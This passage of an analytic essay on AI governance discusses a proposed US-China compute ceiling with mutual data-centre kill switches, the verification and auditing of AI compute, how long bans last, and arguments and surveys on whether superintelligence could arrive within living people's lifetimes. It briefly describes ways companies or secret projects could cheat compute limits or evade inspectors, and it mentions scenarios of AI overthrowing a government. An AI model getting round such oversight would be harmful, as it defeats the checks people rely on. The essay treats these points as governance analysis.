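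The plan also gives each country the means to disable or destroy the other's computers. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, American data centres would be in Mongolia, with chips that need encrypted messages from China to keep running. The threat of losing the computers is meant to guard against a danger that the deal itself creates. Chips continue to pile up while the ceiling limits what developers do with them. If the deal then collapsed, the countries could use all that computing power at once, and AI might improve much faster than it would have without a deal. Someone who already expects disaster loses little by taking that risk. But for someone who thinks a shortage of computers would otherwise keep progress gradual, the deal could cause the explosive progress it is meant to prevent.

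Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that making data centres easy to destroy may not keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence works partly because some weapons would survive a first strike. If a data centre could not survive one, its owner might be tempted to act first in a crisis, or the rival might be tempted to attack after a false alarm. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan covers surveillance and deterrence at length but has almost nothing on how the two countries would make decisions. They would have to agree every time they raised the ceiling, and the country that expected to gain more from the next level would want to raise it sooner.

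The most common objection is political. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside personal interest and greed. But the plan does not depend entirely on goodwill. China might accept because it is behind, and a guaranteed tie would be better than a likely defeat. The United States is ahead, which makes it less likely to accept, so the scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions.

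### What makes a limit easier or harder to keep

Advanced AI depends on chips that very few factories can make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the ones the leading AI companies use. Governments that wanted to restrict the supply would have only a few places to watch. In this respect, AI chips are easier to control than biological weapons, which a small laboratory can make with ordinary equipment.

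However, seeing a data centre from the air does not show what its chips are calculating. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, for safety research and for serving customers, and that auditors check the reports. Without such checks, a company could break nearly any limit on research by using computers that nobody was monitoring.

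In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a slowdown might work under this system. In their example, the slowdown cuts the share of a company's computing used for research on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. They think companies could falsify basic reports too easily, but that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The company would still earn income from its existing models, which should make the limit easier to accept than a complete halt.

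David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verification are not yet ready for governments to rely on. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and using inspectors and satellites to make sure they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centres run under supervision, which would make a treaty much less expensive.

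Good tools may not be enough either. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. The United States feared cheating, the Soviet Union feared spying, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Inspectors in an AI data centre might likewise learn valuable secrets. A country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead in AI would also have little reason to allow inspections.

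Better algorithms would make any limit on chips weaker over time. If building superintelligence took all the world's AI chips one year, a secret project with the 1.5% of chips that *AI 2040*'s inspectors miss would need about 67 years with today's algorithms. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as Scott Alexander estimates they have recently, it would need only about four. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would take more than a decade, which in this example requires algorithms to improve by no more than about 35% a year. Algorithms should improve more slowly under the plan, because researchers need computers to test their ideas, but the plan would also publish all AI research, and people running a secret project could read it.

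Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a further difficulty because nobody can recall them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it planned to release as an open model. Transformer points out that Moonshot did not claim to have caught up with the leading models, and expects China to stop open releases once Chinese models become dangerous. The Chinese government was already considering restrictions. If Transformer is right, open models would give a secret project a better starting point, but not the most advanced systems.

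### Delay and permanent abstention

Keeping a limit on AI for ever would require very different things of people than keeping one for ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the *AI 2040* group believes that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why the deal could not continue indefinitely. Chips and algorithms would improve until an ordinary university had enough computing power to build something dangerous. Arms agreements also tend to break down. The last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme lasted barely two years. Without advanced AI, people would also remain exposed to other dangers that it might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

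Suppose that a worldwide ban has a 3% chance of collapsing in any given year. It then has a 74% chance of lasting ten years (0.97¹⁰) but only about a 5% chance of lasting a hundred. Over a long enough period the ban is almost certain to fail, and if people still exist and know how to build true AI, someone will probably build it. This is the best argument for unconditional inevitability, and it doesn't assume that anyone is especially greedy or reckless.

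But it does require the risk to stay roughly constant, and bans can grow stronger over time as governments get better at enforcing them and people stop wanting what they forbid. If the chance of collapse was 26% in the first decade and halved in each decade after that, the ban would have about a 56% chance of lasting forever. Nobody knows which pattern a ban on AI would follow. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended within two years. The taboo on cloning people has held for thirty, but people have had much less temptation to break it than they would with a ban on AI.

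Almost no influential proposals include a permanent ban. The October 2025 statement would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied, and *AI 2040* is a plan for building it safely. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, but it also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

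## Can superintelligence within living people's lifetimes be ruled out?

People who want to delay superintelligence assume that it might otherwise arrive fairly soon. This claim is much easier to defend than a forecast that it will arrive by a certain date.

Ruling something out means showing that its probability is below some threshold. A lack of proof that it will happen doesn't show this. In 1935 nobody could have proved that nuclear weapons would exist ten years later, but they did. The right threshold depends on the stakes. A 1% chance of rain hardly matters, but few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. For something as consequential as superintelligence, a 1% threshold is generous to the sceptic.

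One could object that this standard would justify almost any fear, since hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero. In a 2017 essay, Kevin Kelly granted that the chance of superhuman AI is "greater than zero" but thought it very unlikely. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which he said people should prepare for without letting it shape their plans for space travel or cities.

But people can estimate how likely an asteroid strike is. One more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance in the next 50 years is about 0.01%, far below the threshold. There is even less reason to fear that the Moon will crash into the Earth this century, because no known process would cause it and the Moon is slowly moving away. Superintelligence has never existed, so no one can calculate its likelihood from past events, but it has a plausible cause, unlike a Moon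 crash.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The best-known account of how superintelligence could arise is the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be even better designers, and people would soon be far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

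Good started with a machine that was already far cleverer than any person. Chalmers's version begins with human-level AI and has three premises, each of which holds only if no defeater intervenes:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI that is more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

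Chalmers bases the second premise on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates intelligent beings but is not extendible, because parents can't have cleverer children just by getting better at it. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can add data and computing power or improve the algorithm. Brain emulation is a harder case because a perfect copy of a brain would be only as clever as the original, although engineers might be able to run it faster.

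The third premise requires each generation of AI to build a better one, without the improvements shrinking too quickly. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better at design than the one before, 50 improvements make the last one about 117 times as good as the first. If the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation will ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

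Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades. If human-level AI arrived in 2042 and each of the next two steps took 30 years, superintelligence would arrive in 2102. A person who is 20 in 2026 would then be 96, and a child born in 2026 would be 76. His argument could therefore be sound even if most of today's adults die before superintelligence arrives.

### Could improvement run out?

Good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. When Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that exponentially growing effort raises ability only one level at a time. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

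Diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion without preventing superintelligence. If the first improvement doubles a system's ability and each later gain is half as large in percentage terms (100%, 50%, 25% and so on), ability levels off at about 4.8 times where it started. Whether that would count as superintelligence depends on how ability is measured.

Kurzweil's steady progress could also be fast enough to produce superintelligence within a lifetime. If each new level takes ten times as much effort as the last, and effort grows tenfold every five years, AI rises by six levels in 30 years. But effort may not keep growing that quickly, because human researchers and money are limited. AI could supply some of the effort itself, because a developer can run many copies of a trained system. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a 2026 write-up of lectures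 by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people.

Kelly also doubts that intelligence can increase without limit. Temperature, speed and other physical quantities are finite, so he expects intelligence to be finite too, and asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum. He may be right that there is a limit, but superintelligence only requires the limit to be well above human level. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. A data centre has none of these restrictions. Evolution, working within them, is very unlikely to have produced the highest intelligence that physics allows.

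### Limits set by experiments

Kelly calls the belief that more intelligence is enough to solve most problems "thinkism". He argues that no amount of thinking about existing papers will show how a cell ages, because biologists have to do experiments and living cells take time to grow. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can save time, but they run faster than reality only because they leave out some of its detail.

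This is a good argument that superintelligence would not cure every disease within weeks of being switched on. It is a much weaker argument that superintelligence will not exist, because a machine could plan experiments far better than any biologist and still have to wait for the results.

Kelly also applies the argument to intelligence itself, since inventing a new kind of mind takes trial and error. But many AI experiments run on computers and take hours or weeks. Even if each took three months, 120 could be run one after another in thirty years, and a company can run many at once. The time needed for experiments may therefore affect whether the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes one year or twenty. That difference matters greatly for safety, but much less for whether someone now aged 20 will live to see superintelligence.

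Some abilities are harder to test on a computer. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra debated this with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He had seen no evidence that more computing power alone would make AI agents reliable, and thought it would take new ideas. But he said he would find it very convincing if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. So his doubts were about how reliable agents were at the time, and a successful demonstration could remove them.

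In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, from February 2026, Cotra suggests that many people who are not very worried about AI expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She proposes measuring that transformation by the speed of progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress at the old pace these fields would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work in 2028. People who answer "two" and "fifty" might give the same date for superintelligence but expect very different futures.

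### Is there a scale of intelligence?

Kelly's most basic objection is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence is not a single quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it has hidden thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at most other things. Kelly expects AI to be similar, with many kinds of machine mind that are each better than people in some ways and worse in others.

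He is probably right that no single number captures intelligence, but a machine can still be better than a person. If it writes better software, makes better medical diagnoses and negotiates better contracts than the best people in each field, we can tell it is ahead without combining those abilities into one score. Bostrom defines superintelligence this way, as a large lead over people in virtually every domain.

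Chalmers replies to the same worry by replacing intelligence with any capacity that helps a system create other systems with more of that capacity, such as, perhaps, skill at AI research. An explosion needs one such capacity, and the abilities people care about have to rise along with it. Training that improved only research skill might produce a brilliant AI researcher that was no better than people at anything else. Chalmers's argument would then fail, even though the machine kept improving itself, because its other abilities would not have risen with its research skill.

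Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything won't be the best at anything. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed, but an AI developer can add more computers. A developer could also combine specialised systems and have another program pass each task to the right one. Together, industrial machines already lift, cut and travel far better than people, though they still cannot replace people in every physical job.

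Part of Kelly's case has weakened since 2017. He wrote that there was no evidence of AI doubling in ability at regular intervals, and the experts he consulted agreed that they had no way to measure it. METR's time horizon now measures AI's ability on well-specified technical tasks, though not intelligence as a whole, and it has doubled many times since then.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

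Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. How likely was it that machines would then greatly surpass "the performance of every human in most professions" within two years, or within 30? These were the median answers in each group, followed by the figures for all respondents:

| Group | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
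|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents, median | 10% | 75% |
| All respondents, mean | 19% | 62% |

Participants in the AGI conferences again raised the overall result. The most-cited authors gave a median probability of 50% for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 75% for all respondents. The 75% is not a consensus, because answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Few respondents expected a sudden jump, and their answers fit a gradual process better than an intelligence explosion.

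AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2022 with a stricter definition. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that, within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines would be vastly better than humans at *all* professions, and an 80% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster. The survey also presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 54% of respondents thought this argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

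In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would within five years, but that covers only the first step. Someone who shared that view and accepted Müller and Bostrom's 75% would think superintelligence likely by about 2061. But a person can believe that today's models are AGI because they can discuss any subject, and still doubt that they are close to outperforming every human expert.

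### Two warnings from November 2026

Some well-informed people now think superintelligence could arrive much sooner than these surveys suggest. In an interview on 16 November 2026 (Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that AI systems much better than humans at almost everything would exist within a year if development did not slow down. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI safe, and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, but he spoke for himself.

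He had been less definite two months earlier. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that his forecast for fully automated AI research was extremely uncertain and that it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

Cotra made her statement on 6 November, the day after METR published its study of Anthropic. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. At twice the old pace, progress that used to take a year takes six months. If that progress doubles the pace again, the next old-style year takes three months, the one after it takes six weeks, and the total approaches

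6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each old-style year of progress doubles the pace. If each one multiplies the pace by only 1.5, the total is 18 months. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, there is no explosion, and ten old-style years of progress take five years.

Cotra also noted that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when capabilities improve at least twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. From her reading of METR's report, she thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

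There are good reasons to doubt these timescales. Mother Jones calls the idea of an AI overthrowing a government by May 2027 an outlier, even among people who worry about AI safety. It also notes that Christiano and Cotra are married, so their similar warnings are not entirely independent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered important. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. One co-author of the METR report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and METR now requires anyone who receives a similar offer to withdraw. Patel asked Christiano why AI revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

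Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks it is clearly a mistake to give that outcome no significant chance.

One can discount Christiano's estimate heavily and still end up above 1%. Someone who thinks his one-in-three estimate has a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise considers superintelligence within a year impossible, should still give it about a 3% chance if development doesn't slow.

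Waiting a year will not settle the matter either. Someone who considers Christiano's 33% and a sceptic's 1% equally credible today should still give Christiano's estimate roughly 40% credence if nothing has happened by November 2027, because Christiano also thought the event would probably not happen by then.

### A calculation for one lifetime

For a longer view, one can combine the surveys. AI Impacts' 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, and Müller and Bostrom's gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within the following 30 years. Multiplying the two gives

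0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%

by 2072, when someone who is 20 in 2026 will be 66.

This is only a rough guide. The surveys define HLMI differently, and machines that met AI Impacts' stricter definition would already be closer to superintelligence, so the second step might be shorter. The figures are also averages and medians from different groups surveyed more than ten years apart, so multiplying them does not give any one person's estimate.

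The calculation omits some possibilities that would raise the result. For example, HLMI might arrive in 2050 and lead to superintelligence by 2060. A baby born in 2026 could also easily live past 2100, so "within living people's lifetimes" allows at least another three decades. But a 20% chance of a disruption or ban that prevented superintelligence until after 2072 would reduce the result to 30%.

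A sceptic can change the inputs:

| Chance of HLMI by 2042 | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50%, as the most-cited authors thought | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 1.3% | 75% | 1% |

So to get below 1%, someone who accepts the survey date for HLMI has to put the chance of the next step at less than 2%. Someone who accepts the 75% has to think HLMI by 2042 is almost impossible. Someone who doubts both still has to put each at around 10%. To rule out superintelligence within the lifetimes of today's children as well, a sceptic would need similarly low figures for much later dates.

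The sceptic must also be very sure of her reasons for these low figures. Suppose she has an argument that superintelligence is impossible before 2072, but would put the chance at 37.5% if that argument were wrong. If she is 95% sure of the argument, she should still give superintelligence a chance of 0.05 × 37.5%, or about 1.9%. To get below 1%, she needs to be more than 97% sure. People can be that sure that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, because it would break laws of physics that experiments have confirmed many times. No objection to superintelligence has comparable support, and Kelly ended his essay by admitting that he could be wrong.

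A ban alone would reduce the probability from 37.5% to 1% only if there were about a 97% chance that governments agree to it in time and that it holds until 2072. A worldwide ban that began today and had a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 25% chance of lasting that long.
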